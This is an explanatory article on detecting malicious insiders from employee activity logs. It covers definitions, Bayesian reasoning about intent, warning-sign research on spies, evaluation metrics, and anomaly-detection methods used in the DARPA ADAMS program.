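# Insider Threat Detection: Inferring Hidden Malicious Intent from Logs and Behavior

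## What is an insider threat, and what would it mean to infer one from logs?

Insider threat detection is a branch of computer security that aims to find people who harm an organization from a trusted position inside it. An insider is a current or former employee, or a trusted partner such as a contractor, with authorized access to the organization's systems or data. Most of the evidence comes from user activity monitoring software, which runs on work computers and records logons, file use, email, web visits, printing and similar events. A detector uses these records to rank people, or single days of a person's work, and an analyst investigates the highest-ranked ones.

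For example, a log might show that an engineer's account copied 300 design files to a removable drive at 23:40 on a Tuesday. The software stores the account name, the time, the file names and the drive's serial number. The engineer may need the files for a customer demonstration the next morning in a building with no network connection. She may be taking work home against company policy, and may leave the drive on a train. She may be starting at a competitor in two weeks and want the designs there. Or someone else may have her password. The log line is the same in all four cases. Mika Aalto, whose company Hoxhunt sells security training, says in *Security Experts Discuss CISA’s Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026) that it is hard to tell with ordinary security tools whether an employee downloaded 50 files for a weekend presentation or to steal them.

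### Who counts as an insider threat

The field has never quite agreed on what an insider threat is. *Defining the Insider Threat* (2008) said that no consistent definition of an insider had emerged, and that this held back research on detection. Much of the disagreement concerns intent. According to SANS's *Decoding Insider Threat*, most people have in mind a trusted person who does harm on purpose, while many organizations work from official definitions that also include accidents. In the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) define the threat broadly, as the potential for someone with present or past authorized access to use it, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could hurt the organization. They belong to the CERT group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has collected insider cases since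 2001. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is broader still. It counts anyone with knowledge of an organization as an insider, and includes workplace violence and terrorism among the harms.

A broad definition of insider threat suits a security manager, who has to deal with lost laptops as well as thieves. Narrower terms are more useful for detection, because a thief and a careless colleague can leave identical records but deserve very different treatment.

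A malicious insider deliberately abuses authorized access. CERT's fuller definition, as SANS quotes it, covers access that the person "intentionally exceeded or misused". A clerk who borrows a manager's login to open the payroll exceeds his access, while a salesman who exports the customer list he works with every day and takes it to a rival misuses his. Access controls don't stop the salesman, since he is authorized to open the list.

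A careless insider does harm without meaning to. CISA separates negligence, where someone knows the policy and ignores it, from accidents, such as mistyping an address and sending a confidential document to a competitor. Senior staff pose this risk too. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) describes how CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, under a temporary exception from CISA's parent department, and classifies the episode as an everyday, non-malicious risk.

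A masquerader is an outsider using an insider's account, though some writers include a colleague who borrows it. In *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research*, Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo distinguish masqueraders from legitimate users who turn on the organization, whom they call traitors. A masquerader who has the victim's password still lacks the victim's habits. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search-Behavior Modeling Approach* uses this difference, hypothesizing that people search their own files in a narrow, targeted way, while an intruder who doesn't know the layout has to rummage. A traitor already knows the layout and has the habits of the account's owner.

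### The main kinds of harm

Sabotage is deliberate damage to equipment, systems or data, such as deleting code to stop normal operations. Theft of intellectual property covers trade secrets, designs and inventions, and CISA counts it as theft even when the thief came up with the idea. Fraud is the illicit use of the organization's money or property for personal gain. Espionage is spying to obtain confidential information for a foreign government or a commercial rival.

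These harms leave different traces, and some leave none. Gardner and colleagues list the most common ways data left the organization in the CERT collection of more than 3,000 incidents, in all of which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. Email was used in 141 incidents, removable media in 90, paper in 80, the web in 61 and word of mouth in 42. A detector that monitors removable drives might catch the engineer, but not a colleague who memorizes a formula and tells it to someone.

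### From a log line to an intention

Write *I* for the person's intent, with *I* = 1 for a malicious insider and *I* = 0 for everyone else. Nobody can observe *I*. Write *x* for the observations, meaning whatever the logs contain. The quantity an investigator wants is P(*I* = 1 | *x*), the probability of malicious intent given the record. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, breaks it into parts:

$$\frac{P(I=1\mid x)}{P(I=0\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid I=1)}{P(x\mid I=0)}\times\frac{P(I=1)}{P(I=0)}$$

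The probability that a given record came from a malicious insider depends on how often malicious insiders produce such a record, how often innocent people do, and how common malicious insiders are. This last figure, the base rate, is very small in most organizations, which lowers the probability even when the record is much more typical of malicious insiders than of innocent people.

Most detectors estimate only P(*x* | *I* = 0), or something close to it. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, describe a whole battery of algorithms and note that every one rests on comparing the observed data with what entirely normal behavior would produce. Where the comparison uses an explicit probability model, a natural score for the oddness of a record is

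$$A(x)=-\log P(x\mid \text{normal})$$

so that the rarer the record, the higher the score. There is a good practical reason to stop there. Any company has millions of normal records to learn from and hardly any malicious ones.

A high score cannot replace the missing term, P(*x* | *I* = 1). Suppose the company moves to a new building, and for a week everybody logs on from unfamiliar machines at unfamiliar hours. Their records are very improbable under last month's model, so every score goes up. But the move affects thieves and honest staff alike, so the ratio in the formula stays near 1 and the odds of malice barely change.

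To get from an odd record to a malicious insider, a detector's owner needs two further assumptions. Write *H* for the event that the recorded act harms the organization. Then

$$P(H, I=1\mid x)=P(H\mid x)\times P(I=1\mid H,x)$$

An analyst who infers harm from an unusual record assumes that unusual records contain harmful acts much more often than ordinary ones do. Inferring intent as well requires assuming that when an unusual act does harm, the person usually meant it to. In a hypothetical company with 200 nights of unusual copying a year, 10 nights end in harm, and the harm is deliberate in 3 of those. A detector that finds unusual copying perfectly would be right about malice in 3 cases out of 200.

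Deadlines, new projects and job changes can all cause unusual behavior that is harmless. Ben Salem and colleagues point out that a traitor may also do damage while behaving normally, which leaves nothing unusual to detect. Even when activity is harmful, the account's owner may not have intended harm, because they may have been careless or an outsider may have used their stolen password.

*Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) states the problem clearly. It describes artificial employee records generated for ADAMS, an insider threat detection program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One hypothesis is that a system detects the users who rank in the top 0.1% by use of removable drives. Another is that those users are more likely to be malicious insiders. Artificial data can confirm the first hypothesis, which only requires counting, but can't test the second, because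 that is a claim about real people and the users in the data are invented. The paper compares this to a census, where invented forms can test whether software recognizes handwriting but could hardly show that it can infer the census-taker's state of mind.

The same point applies to an older dataset that Ben Salem and colleagues describe. Schonlau and others built it from the Unix commands of 70 people, treating 50 as victims and inserting blocks of 100 commands from the other 20 into the victims' records. Eleven detection methods had false alarm rates of 1.3% to 7.7% and miss rates of 24.2% to 65.8%, which are respectable results for telling one person's commands from another's. But the 20 "attackers" were ordinary computer users, so the data contained no malice. A method could have caught every inserted block without showing that it could detect malice. Ben Salem and colleagues conclude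 in their survey that most of this work failed to reveal or clarify the user's intent.

A more modest goal is to treat anomalies as cues for collecting further information, as DARPA described them, and leave the verdict to a later stage. Much of the information that would distinguish a thief from an engineer with a deadline is not in the activity log. Senator and colleagues mention personnel records, organizational charts, project assignments, and work hours and locations. Adding these sources enlarges *x* in the formula. A calendar entry for Wednesday's demonstration lowers the probability that the engineer is stealing, and a letter of resignation raises it. Neither is conclusive, because an engineer who has resigned may still have a demonstration to give.

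### Why insiders are harder to find than outside attackers

An outside attacker has to get in first, usually by guessing or stealing a password, exploiting a flaw or planting malware. Defenders can look for each of these violations, whatever the attacker plans to do next. A malicious insider doesn't need to break in, because she logs on with her own password. She also knows where the valuable files are, and often knows the security procedures too. In Alger, Aalto describes the search for insiders as looking for "needles in boxes of needles".

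A more important reason, according to Senator and colleagues, is that a malicious insider mostly does her job, and malicious acts are a small part of her activity. Their database recorded roughly 1,000 actions per day for each of about 5,500 employees of a real company. Independent testers added invented malicious activity to some of these employees' records, affecting about 0.2% of users and 0.08% of user-days (a user-day is everything one user did on one day). Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that even these simulated insiders did only honest work on more than half their days. Each step of a theft, such as opening the file, plugging in the drive or sending the email, may also be legitimate on its own, so only the combination reveals the theft, and sometimes only to someone who knows the context.

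Chance therefore plays a large part in discovery. Rogue software tapped the phones of the Greek prime minister and other officials through a switch at Vodafone Greece, a case that Ben Salem and colleagues attribute to an insider in their survey. The tapping was discovered well after it began, when a botched update to the rogue software happened to conflict with other processes on the system and set off alarms.

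### How to score a detector

Suppose 5 of a company's 1,000 employees are malicious insiders, a base rate of 0.5%. A detector ranks all 1,000 employees from most to least suspicious and places the five insiders at positions 3, 8, 21, 44 and 160. The table shows the results at different cut-offs, using these invented numbers.

| Employees flagged | Malicious | Innocent | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Lift |
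|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 2 | 8 | 40% | 0.8% | 20% | 40 |
| Top 50 | 4 | 46 | 80% | 4.6% | 8% | 16 |
| Top 200 | 5 | 195 | 100% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 5 |
| All 1,000 | 5 | 995 | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 1 |

Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of malicious cases that the detector flags. With a cut-off of 50 names, that is 4 out of 5. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 46 out of 995. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious, here 4 out of 50. The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, and the difference matters to the people flagged. Although the detector flags fewer than one in twenty innocent employees, 92% of the people it flags are innocent. Lift is precision divided by the base rate. Here it is 16, which means malicious insiders are 16 times as common in the top 50 as in the company as a whole.

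A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves down the ranking. AUC, the area under that curve, equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious case ranks above a randomly chosen innocent one. The example has 5 × 995 = 4,975 pairs of one malicious and one innocent person. The malicious person ranks higher in 4,754 of them, so the AUC is 4,754 / 4,975, or about 0.96. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

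A ranking with an AUC of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, can still have 46 innocent people among its first 50 names. This is possible because AUC covers the entire list, including the hundreds of positions that no analyst will reach. Senator and colleagues therefore also report average lift and the number of true cases in the top 50, the top 100 and so on.

The unit of counting also matters. If an insider steals on ten days and the detector flags one of those days, recall is 10% when counted by user-day, though that one flag may be enough for an investigator to find the person.

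Every figure in the table depends on ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of which cases are malicious. Data from an invented company includes this knowledge by design. Senator and colleagues used data from a real company, so they had to treat all the activity they collected as legitimate, except what the testers had added. This was reasonable because malicious insiders are rare, but if one of the 5,500 employees was stealing and a detector ranked him first, he would have been counted as a false alarm.

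## What signs did known insiders leave before they were caught?

Different kinds of people commit sabotage, theft and fraud, and at different points in their employment. Much of the evidence comes from court cases that the CERT group at Carnegie Mellon collected. In *Use of Domain Knowledge to Detect Insider Threats in Computer Activities*, Young, Goldberg and colleagues (2013) condensed these cases into profiles while building detectors for ADAMS. They drew on CERT's guide to insider threats, two studies CERT wrote with the US Secret Service, and their own experience.

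| | Saboteur | Thief of intellectual property | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Technical staff with privileged access, such as system administrators | Scientists, engineers and salespeople | Lower-level employees |
| Usual motive | Revenge | Dissatisfaction, a dispute or ambition | Money, from hardship or greed |
| Timing | Prepares before dismissal, attacks after leaving | Often steals before moving to a new company | Stays, because the fraud needs continued access |
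| Expected traces | Probing for weak points, trial insertions, planted malware | Locating data, testing access, gathering files, copying them out | Trial changes to records, then altered data and false accounts |

The last row is weaker evidence than the first two because nobody counted how many real insiders left each trace. The row comes from a model of insider activity that the team built after consulting a retired US intelligence officer.

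A saboteur who plants code in her last week may have no working account to monitor by the time the damage occurs. A fraudster may never resign, so a detector that focuses on departing staff would miss him. Thieves usually take what they regard as their own work, so they often copy files they open every day. Some ambitious thieves also recruit colleagues to get the rest of the material.

*Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (Young, Memory and colleagues, 2014) cites, in parentheses, a CERT finding that two thirds of known insider scenarios unfold in less than a month. Each case planted in the ADAMS data had to fit within one month, so the tests excluded the slowest third of known scenarios. The paper doesn't give the number of cases behind the finding or say when a scenario starts. A month is plausible if a scenario starts when an engineer first copies a file for a competitor, but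 looks much too short if it starts when she first resents her manager.

### The critical path

The trouble that leads up to an attack can last for years. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) draws on studies and case histories of espionage, leaks, sabotage and workplace violence to describe it as a path with four elements.

The path begins with predispositions, which a person brings to the job. Shaw and Sellers list psychiatric and medical conditions that affect judgment, poor social skills, earlier rule-breaking, contacts with criminals or adversaries, and unusual travel. In a 2010 study they cite, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had problems with alcohol. In an early study of attacks on critical infrastructure, 30% of the insiders had significant earlier violations, some of which had led to arrest.

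Stressors come next, and may be personal, professional or financial. One analysis found that 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review, before they first communicated with a foreign government, and 92% had at least one before they handed over controlled information. Some stressors have nothing to do with work. Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian employee, did most of his spying during the three years his wife was dying of cancer.

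Concerning behaviors are actions that supervisors and colleagues can see, such as lateness, arguments, security violations and unreported foreign travel. Shaw and Sellers report that 80% of the offenders in a study of computer attacks had already come to their organization's attention for such behavior. Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst who gave classified files to WikiLeaks, had posted a video on YouTube from inside a secure facility. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow inside the FBI, had broken into his supervisor's computer.

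The fourth element is the organization's response, which can make things worse. The Army ignored a recommendation to discharge Manning and psychological advice against deploying her. After a violent episode, it took away her weapon but left her access to classified information. Other employers overreact. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' communications. Several years later he launched hacking attacks against the company, blaming the humiliating way security staff had treated him. Shaw and Sellers report that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure systems, although their footnotes don't make clear which study produced this figure.

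Insiders usually prepare before they attack. In a study of the financial sector, others could have noticed the planning in 37% of cases. Most of these cases, about a third of all the attacks, involved online behavior, either alone or with offline behavior. In 31% of attacks, somebody else, most often a coworker, had specific information about the insider's plans or activities. These signs are useful leads, but each was missing in more than 60% of the attacks.

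Shaw and Sellers claim that these factors appear in roughly this order and that risk rises as they accumulate. They base the order on a preliminary, unpublished analysis from 2010, and later in the article they list it as a hypothesis for researchers to test. They are more confident about predispositions, writing that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." This claim is hard to test because whoever writes up a case is likely to see a person who betrayed their employer as badly adjusted.

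### American spies since 1947

The US Defense Department keeps its own case database at the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which it founded after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) was the first published report from the database and covered 117 people. A 2002 report covered 150.

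Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, extended the count of American spies to 209 and grouped them by when they began. Money was a motive for 41% of those who started before 1980 and 45% of those who started in the 1980s, but only 28% of the 67 who started in 1990 or later. Divided loyalties came second in this last group, at 22%, and 68% of the group received no payment. A detector that looks only for unexplained wealth or debt would therefore miss many of the recent cases. About 60% of the recent group volunteered. Of those who were recruited, 40% were recruited by family or friends.

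Some of the change over time reflects what the authorities chose to prosecute. In the first two groups, about 95% had committed classic espionage, which is passing national security information to a foreign government. In the most recent group, the share was 78%. Herbig attributes the drop to the authorities increasingly treating leaks, export violations and other offenses as espionage. Leakers and paid agents may have different motives, so including leakers can change the profile of the average spy even if no individual spy behaves differently.

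The database reports also leave out cases that remain secret. According to the 2002 report, as quoted by History News Network, government records include more espionage cases than the report describes, and access to them is classified.

### Attempts to measure the signs

Several researchers have tried to measure the disgruntlement and withdrawal described in case histories, in some cases by asking experts. *Detecting Insider Threats Through Language Change* (Taylor et al., 2013) cites a behavioral model that Greitzer and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory published in 2010. The professionals Greitzer's group surveyed associated disgruntlement with angry outbursts, confrontational behavior and a generally negative mood. Such a survey is a sensible way to choose what to measure, but it can't show that angry employees attack more often than calm ones. It records what worries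 professionals, and they have mostly learned what to worry about from the same well-known cases.

In an experiment, Taylor and colleagues paid 54 final-year psychology students £50 each to spend six hours in a mock police investigation, working in teams and communicating by email. After the first of four rounds, the researchers secretly offered 14 randomly chosen students £20 each to pass information to an outsider. All 14 agreed, and they received further paid tasks in the later rounds. The researchers then used a word-counting program to compare these students' emails with those of the other 40.

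The insiders began to use more personal pronouns, especially "I" and "you", and more words associated with cognitive effort, such as "should" and "maybe". The effects were modest. Eta squared, the share of variation in scores that an effect accounts for, was 0.10 for personal pronouns and 0.07 for cognitive words. The predicted rise in negative emotion words was not statistically significant across the whole experiment, though there was a difference in the first round after recruitment.

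The insiders' writing also drifted away from that of their teammates. Taylor and colleagues measured this with language style matching, which compares how often two people use small function words. If *p* and *q* are the percentages of, say, articles in two people's emails, then

$$\text{LSM}=1-\frac{|p-q|}{p+q+0.0001}$$

If articles make up 6% of the words in one student's emails and 4% in a teammate's, the pair scores about 0.8, where 1 means the percentages are identical. The full measure averages the scores for nine such word categories. Scores fell for everybody as the tasks got harder, but they fell faster for the insiders (eta squared of 0.05 for the difference in slope).

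Combining these measures in a statistical model gave much better results. The AUC was 0.80 using one round of insider activity, 0.86 using two and 0.96 using all three. It would be a mistake to expect similar results elsewhere.

 

The final model had 18 terms for only 14 insiders, and the researchers tested it on the same students they had used to fit it. They acknowledge that this may have inflated its accuracy. The model classified 93% of the students correctly, while calling everyone innocent would have been right for 74%.

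The study assigned the insider role at random, so the insiders differed from their teammates in debts, grievances and drinking problems only by chance, and the secret task probably caused the change in language. But the students had permission to betray their teams and no reason to resent them. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of hiding a second task from colleagues, which employees also do when they secretly apply for other jobs or help with a confidential investigation.

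A later test used interviews from the same simulation, so it isn't an independent replication. Martlew, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an 'Insider Language Index' as a composite measure*, analyzed 54 interviews that former and serving police investigators conducted after the simulation. They count 9 insiders, while Taylor and colleagues count 14. "I" made up 9.1% of the insiders' words and 5.3% of everyone else's, a very large difference (partial eta squared of 0.46). Insiders also used more negative emotion words and more cognitive words. The researchers used these results to build an index that they describe as generalizable.

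The details make the pronoun result harder to interpret. In the interviews, insiders said "I" twice as often as the others when describing the first round, before anyone had recruited them. When they described the second round, in which their secret work began, there was no significant difference. In the emails, however, it was in the second round that insiders clearly used more personal pronouns than their teammates. The strain of lying to an investigator may explain the interview result, since the experimenters had offered the insiders an incentive to deceive. Or these nine people may just happen to talk about themselves more. Martlew and colleagues also note that other research has found liars using fewer personal pronouns, to distance themselves from their story, so whether deception raises or lowers pronoun use may depend on the setting.

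### Why a common sign can say little

Suppose that 92% of spies had a bad experience at work before they handed over secrets. To judge whether such an experience helps identify a spy, an investigator also needs to know what share of loyal employees had one. A sign's usefulness depends on the likelihood ratio, the first term on the right of Bayes' rule, which is the share of malicious insiders who show the sign divided by the share of innocent people who do.

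Case studies of spies can show how common a sign was among insiders, but not how common it is among innocent employees. Measuring that requires a comparison group of innocent employees, ideally including people who were just as stressed or disgruntled, and most case studies don't have one.

In a hypothetical organization of 10,000 employees, 10 are malicious, and 9 of those 10 show a certain sign. The table gives four possibilities for how many of the other 9,990 also show it.

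| Innocent employees with the sign | Likelihood ratio | People with the sign | Share of them who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 9,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 5,004 | 0.18% |
| 10% | 9 | 1,008 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 90 | about 109 | about 8% |

A study of the ten insiders would report the same 90% in all four rows, even though the sign in the first row is useless for identifying insiders. Bad reviews, difficult colleagues and money worries are common enough that many signs on the critical path probably belong nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

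Studying only the insiders who got caught can also make a warning sign look more common among insiders than it is. Imagine 100 malicious insiders, of whom 50 quarrel openly with colleagues and 50 stay quiet. If employers catch 40% of the quarrelsome ones and 10% of the quiet ones, the case files will contain 20 quarrelsome insiders and 5 quiet ones. A researcher would conclude from these files that 80% of malicious insiders quarrel, when the true figure is 50%. If security staff then watch quarrelsome employees more closely, quarrelsome insiders will make up an even larger share of the next set of case files.

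Hindsight adds to the problem, because investigators search a spy's past far more thoroughly than anyone searches a loyal colleague's. Shaw and Sellers cite the travel history of Ana Montes, a US defense analyst who spied for Cuba. Her travels included childhood summers with family in Puerto Rico and a college year in Madrid, where Cuban intelligence may have recruited her. Case histories leave out the many loyal employees who also studied abroad.

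The same selection affects tests of detectors. Senator and colleagues explain that the ADAMS testers based their planted cases on studies of known attacks. Finding these cases therefore shows that a detector can recognize activity like that of insiders who were caught.

### What the models' users reply

Shaw and Sellers accept much of this. They write that the ability to predict who will commit a harmful insider act is "not well established", and that only a small minority of people with the predispositions they list ever commit one. They defend the model by arguing that it depends on factors accumulating, and that very few employees show all of them.

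This is a good reply, and its strength can be tested with invented numbers. Suppose each of the four elements applies to 80% of malicious insiders and 30% of innocent employees. If the elements were independent, about 4 of the 10 insiders in the example would show all four, along with 81 innocent people. Nearly 5% of the people flagged would then be malicious, which is much better than most single signs achieve. But these problems tend to occur together. Heavy drinking, for example, can lead to debts, lateness and a clumsy reprimand from a manager. If 6 insiders and 300 innocent employees showed all four elements, the share would fall to 2%. Shaw and Sellers don't say how many innocent employees show all four.

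They also propose a narrower use, helping investigators prioritize employees who have already come to their attention. The calculation is more favorable here. If 10% of the people under review are malicious, an employee who shows a sign with a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 has about a 17% probability of being malicious. That could reasonably affect whom an investigator interviews first, but it is nowhere near enough to accuse anyone.

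Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* adds "crime scripts", the sequences of actions that accompany an insider's act, to the model and stresses how much practitioners have contributed to it. Practitioners' experience can show that the categories are workable and that investigators find them helpful. Measuring accuracy would take a study in which assessors don't know whether the person they are scoring is a confirmed insider, an employee whom investigators cleared, or an ordinary member of staff.

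The model is also useful because it can prompt employers to help employees as well as suspect them. Shaw and Sellers say that a successful intervention can take someone off the path, and an offer of debt counseling does little harm if the employee was never going to steal anything. But success is hard to verify, because an employee who stays loyal after receiving help might have stayed loyal anyway. They also say that a heavy-handed investigation can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, so a false alarm may weaken security as well as harm the employee.

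## How does a detector turn activity logs into a ranked list of suspects?

To rank user-days, a detector has to reduce the events in each one to a single score. PRODIGAL, which the defense contractor SAIC and four universities built for ADAMS, scored about 150,000 user-days a month. One user-day, the Tuesday when the engineer copied 300 design files to a removable drive, can illustrate the steps.

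### From events to features

PRODIGAL takes a copy of the activity log with codes in place of people's names and computes features, which are numbers that summarize the day. The engineer's features might include 300 file events on removable drives, 340 file events in all, 12 emails and 2 print jobs. The ratio of removable-drive events to all file events is then 0.88. A colleague with 300 removable-drive events but 3,000 file events in all would have a ratio of 0.1.

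Senator and colleagues list 111 features, of which 28 concern files and 28 are ratios. The rest cover email, web use, printing, logins and shared resources. A retired intelligence officer who advised the team divided an insider's work into five stages: exploration, experimentation, exploitation, execution and escape. The team chose features that might show traces of these stages.

A daily count omits the order of events and which files the engineer copied. The choice of features also limits what a detector can find. One PRODIGAL detector that used only web activity did poorly in the first tests because the planted insiders did little on the web.

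Features that vary little between user-days can still help a detector rank suspects. When Senator and colleagues removed the 29 least variable of the 83 features in one of their best detectors, its AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793. They concluded that analysts who concentrate on a few obviously useful features would miss important combinations of weak ones.

### Unusual compared with what?

A count of 300 files means little until the detector compares it with other counts. The table shows three such comparisons, using invented numbers. The percentile is the share of comparison counts lower than the engineer's.

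| Comparison | Median files copied | Difference from median | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her 20 other workdays that month | 5 | 295 | 100 |
| 1,000 other employees that day | 0 | 300 | 97 |
| 25 colleagues in field engineering that day | 280 | 20 | 56 |

Tuesday was the engineer's most extreme day of the month, but it was ordinary for a field engineer. Comparing her with everyone on the same day removes the effect of company-wide events, such as an office move. Comparing her with a peer group, the colleagues who do similar work, accounts for the demands of the job.

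A percentile ignores the size of the gap, so the engineer would score 100 against her own past whether she copied 300 files or 30,000. This prevents one enormous backup from distorting the scale for everyone else. But every employee scores 100 on their busiest day, even if they copied only six files, so ranking by a single feature would put thousands of user-days at the top. The method becomes useful when a detector combines many features, because few people have their most extreme copying, printing and late logins on the same day.

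Senator and colleagues tried several such comparisons on two months of data and found that percentiles over each user's own days worked best. Young and colleagues reported in 2014 that the best detector in each of the following six months used either raw counts or a comparison with the whole company. The early result may partly reflect the test design, since adding a burst of malicious activity to someone's normal month makes those days stand out from that person's other days.

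Eldardiry (2013) points out that comparing people only with their own past produces a lot of false alarms, because people's behavior changes for many innocent reasons. This approach can also miss gradual theft. Young and colleagues note that insiders who adopt malicious habits slowly can make those habits part of their baseline, so the habits look normal. If the engineer had copied five more files each week for a year, no single day would have looked very different from the days before it.

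### Scoring many features at once

An indicator detector looks for outliers in one or two kinds of activity, such as copying to removable drives. An anomaly detector uses many features together, so it can find days on which each feature's value is ordinary but the combination is rare. Several of PRODIGAL's anomaly detectors estimate a density *f*(*x*), which is low where similar user-days are rare, and rank the days from lowest density to highest.

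**Gaussian mixtures.** A Gaussian mixture model describes the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Cluster *k* has a center μ, a spread Σ and a weight *w*, which is the share of user-days that belong to it. The program first guesses these values. It then calculates how likely each user-day is to belong to each cluster, uses those probabilities to update the values, and repeats these two steps until the fit stops improving.

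Suppose 70% of user-days belong to office staff, who open about 20 files a day with a standard deviation of 5. The other 30% belong to engineers, who open about 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The combined probability density is 0.056 at 20 files, 0.0008 at 60 and 0.006 at 100. The 60-file day has the lowest density, so it is the most anomalous of the three, even though it is the closest to the company average of 44. Sixty files is high for an office worker and low for an engineer.

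A single mixture can underestimate the density between its clusters, so ordinary days that fall there can look strange. Senator and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting many mixtures with varying numbers of clusters, each to a different random resample of the data, and averaging their densities.

Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the **isolation forest** in 2008. It measures how easily random cuts separate a record from the others, without estimating density. The program takes a random sample of user-days, often 256, picks a feature at random, and splits the records at a random value between that feature's lowest and highest in the sample. It keeps splitting each part the same way to form a tree, and builds many trees from different samples. As ML Compiled's *Anomaly detection* explains, a point in a sparse region takes fewer splits to isolate because it has fewer neighbors.

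If five days have file counts of 0, 2, 5, 6 and 300, the first cut falls somewhere between 0 and 300. It isolates the day with 300 files whenever it falls above 6, which happens 98% of the time. The other four days usually need several more cuts. The score is

$$s(x)=2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)},\qquad c(n)=2\bigl(\ln(n-1)+0.5772\bigr)-\frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

where *h̄*(*x*) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the record, and *c*(*n*) is the number that a typical record needs in a sample of size *n*. For 256 records, *c* is about 10.2. A user-day that needs 4 cuts on average scores 0.76, one that needs 10.2 scores 0.5, and one that needs 14 scores 0.39. To save time, the program usually stops after about eight levels and estimates the remaining cuts from the number of records still together.

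**Classifier-adjusted density estimation.** This method turns the problem into one that ordinary classifiers can solve. The program first chooses a simple density *u*(*x*), for example by treating all the features as independent. It generates artificial records from *u*, as many as there are real ones, and trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If *p*(*x*) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that record *x* is real, and *f*(*x*) is the unknown density of real records, then Bayes' rule gives

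$$p(x)=\frac{f(x)}{f(x)+u(x)}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x)=u(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}$$

Training with unequal numbers of real and artificial records would multiply the result by a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

For example, suppose 20% of real user-days include late work and 20% include copying to a drive, but only 0.5% include both. If the two were independent, both would occur on 4% of days, so *u* = 0.04. Among 10,000 real and 10,000 artificial records, about 50 real ones and 400 artificial ones include both. A good classifier therefore gives *p* = 50/450, or about 0.11. The formula gives 0.04 × 0.11/0.89 = 0.005, which is the correct share. A program could count the days directly if there were only two features, but with 88, almost every combination is unique, so the classifier has to generalize from similar records.

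The value of 0.11 is the probability that a record with this combination came from the real data rather than the artificial set. It doesn't mean that the employee has an 89% chance of being malicious, because the calculation used no malicious records.

Hempstalk, Frank and Witten described an earlier version of the method in *One-Class Classification by Combining Density and Class Probability Estimation*. Friedland, Gentzel and Jensen (2014) tested it more widely in *Classifier-Adjusted Density Estimation for Anomaly Detection and One-Class Classification*. They found that multiplying by *u* matters most for records far from anything in the training data, where the classifier is unreliable. Because *u* is close to zero for these records, they get a low density whatever the classifier's output. In tests on 13 public datasets, the full formula beat the classifier alone, on average, for all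 15 pairings of a starting density and a classifier.

The method also handled irrelevant features well, which matters because most of the hundred or so features have nothing to do with any particular theft. Friedland and colleagues compared it with local outlier factor, a popular method that measures how crowded a record's surroundings are relative to those of its neighbors. As they added up to 80 noise features to artificial data, local outlier factor's ranking got worse quickly, while the better versions of their method declined gradually. But no version was reliable on all the data. One that started from a uniform density had an AUC of 0.978 on the ADAMS data for October and 0.483, slightly worse than chance, on the data for February.

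Other PRODIGAL detectors get an anomaly score from a classifier or predictor without estimating a density in this way. One repeatedly splits the real data into random halves and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The halves differ only by chance, but a flexible classifier memorizes some isolated records, and those get high scores. Another predicts each feature from all the others, so a day scores high if, for example, its print count doesn't fit its login and email counts.

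### Detectors that learn sequences

Detectors that use the order of events are also based on prediction. Copying files, emailing a competitor and deleting a log may each be common, but they rarely occur in that order within ten minutes.

A hidden Markov model assumes that a person moves between a few unobserved states, each of which tends to produce certain events. The states might turn out to correspond to desk work, meetings and preparing for a trip, though the program has no names for them. The probability of a sequence of events *x* is a sum over every possible sequence of states *z*:

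$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\sum_{z_1,\dots,z_T}\pi(z_1)\,b(x_1\mid z_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}a(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\,b(x_t\mid z_t)$$

Here π is the probability of starting in each state, *a* is the probability of moving from one state to the next, and *b* is the probability of each event given the state. The program learns all three from past records. A suitable score is −log *P* divided by the number of events, so that a day doesn't score higher just because it has more events.

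Senator and colleagues applied hidden Markov models at several time scales because they hypothesized that an insider would find it harder to hide at all of them at once. A thief who copies 15 files a day for 20 days might look normal in a daily model, but the monthly total of 300 could stand out.

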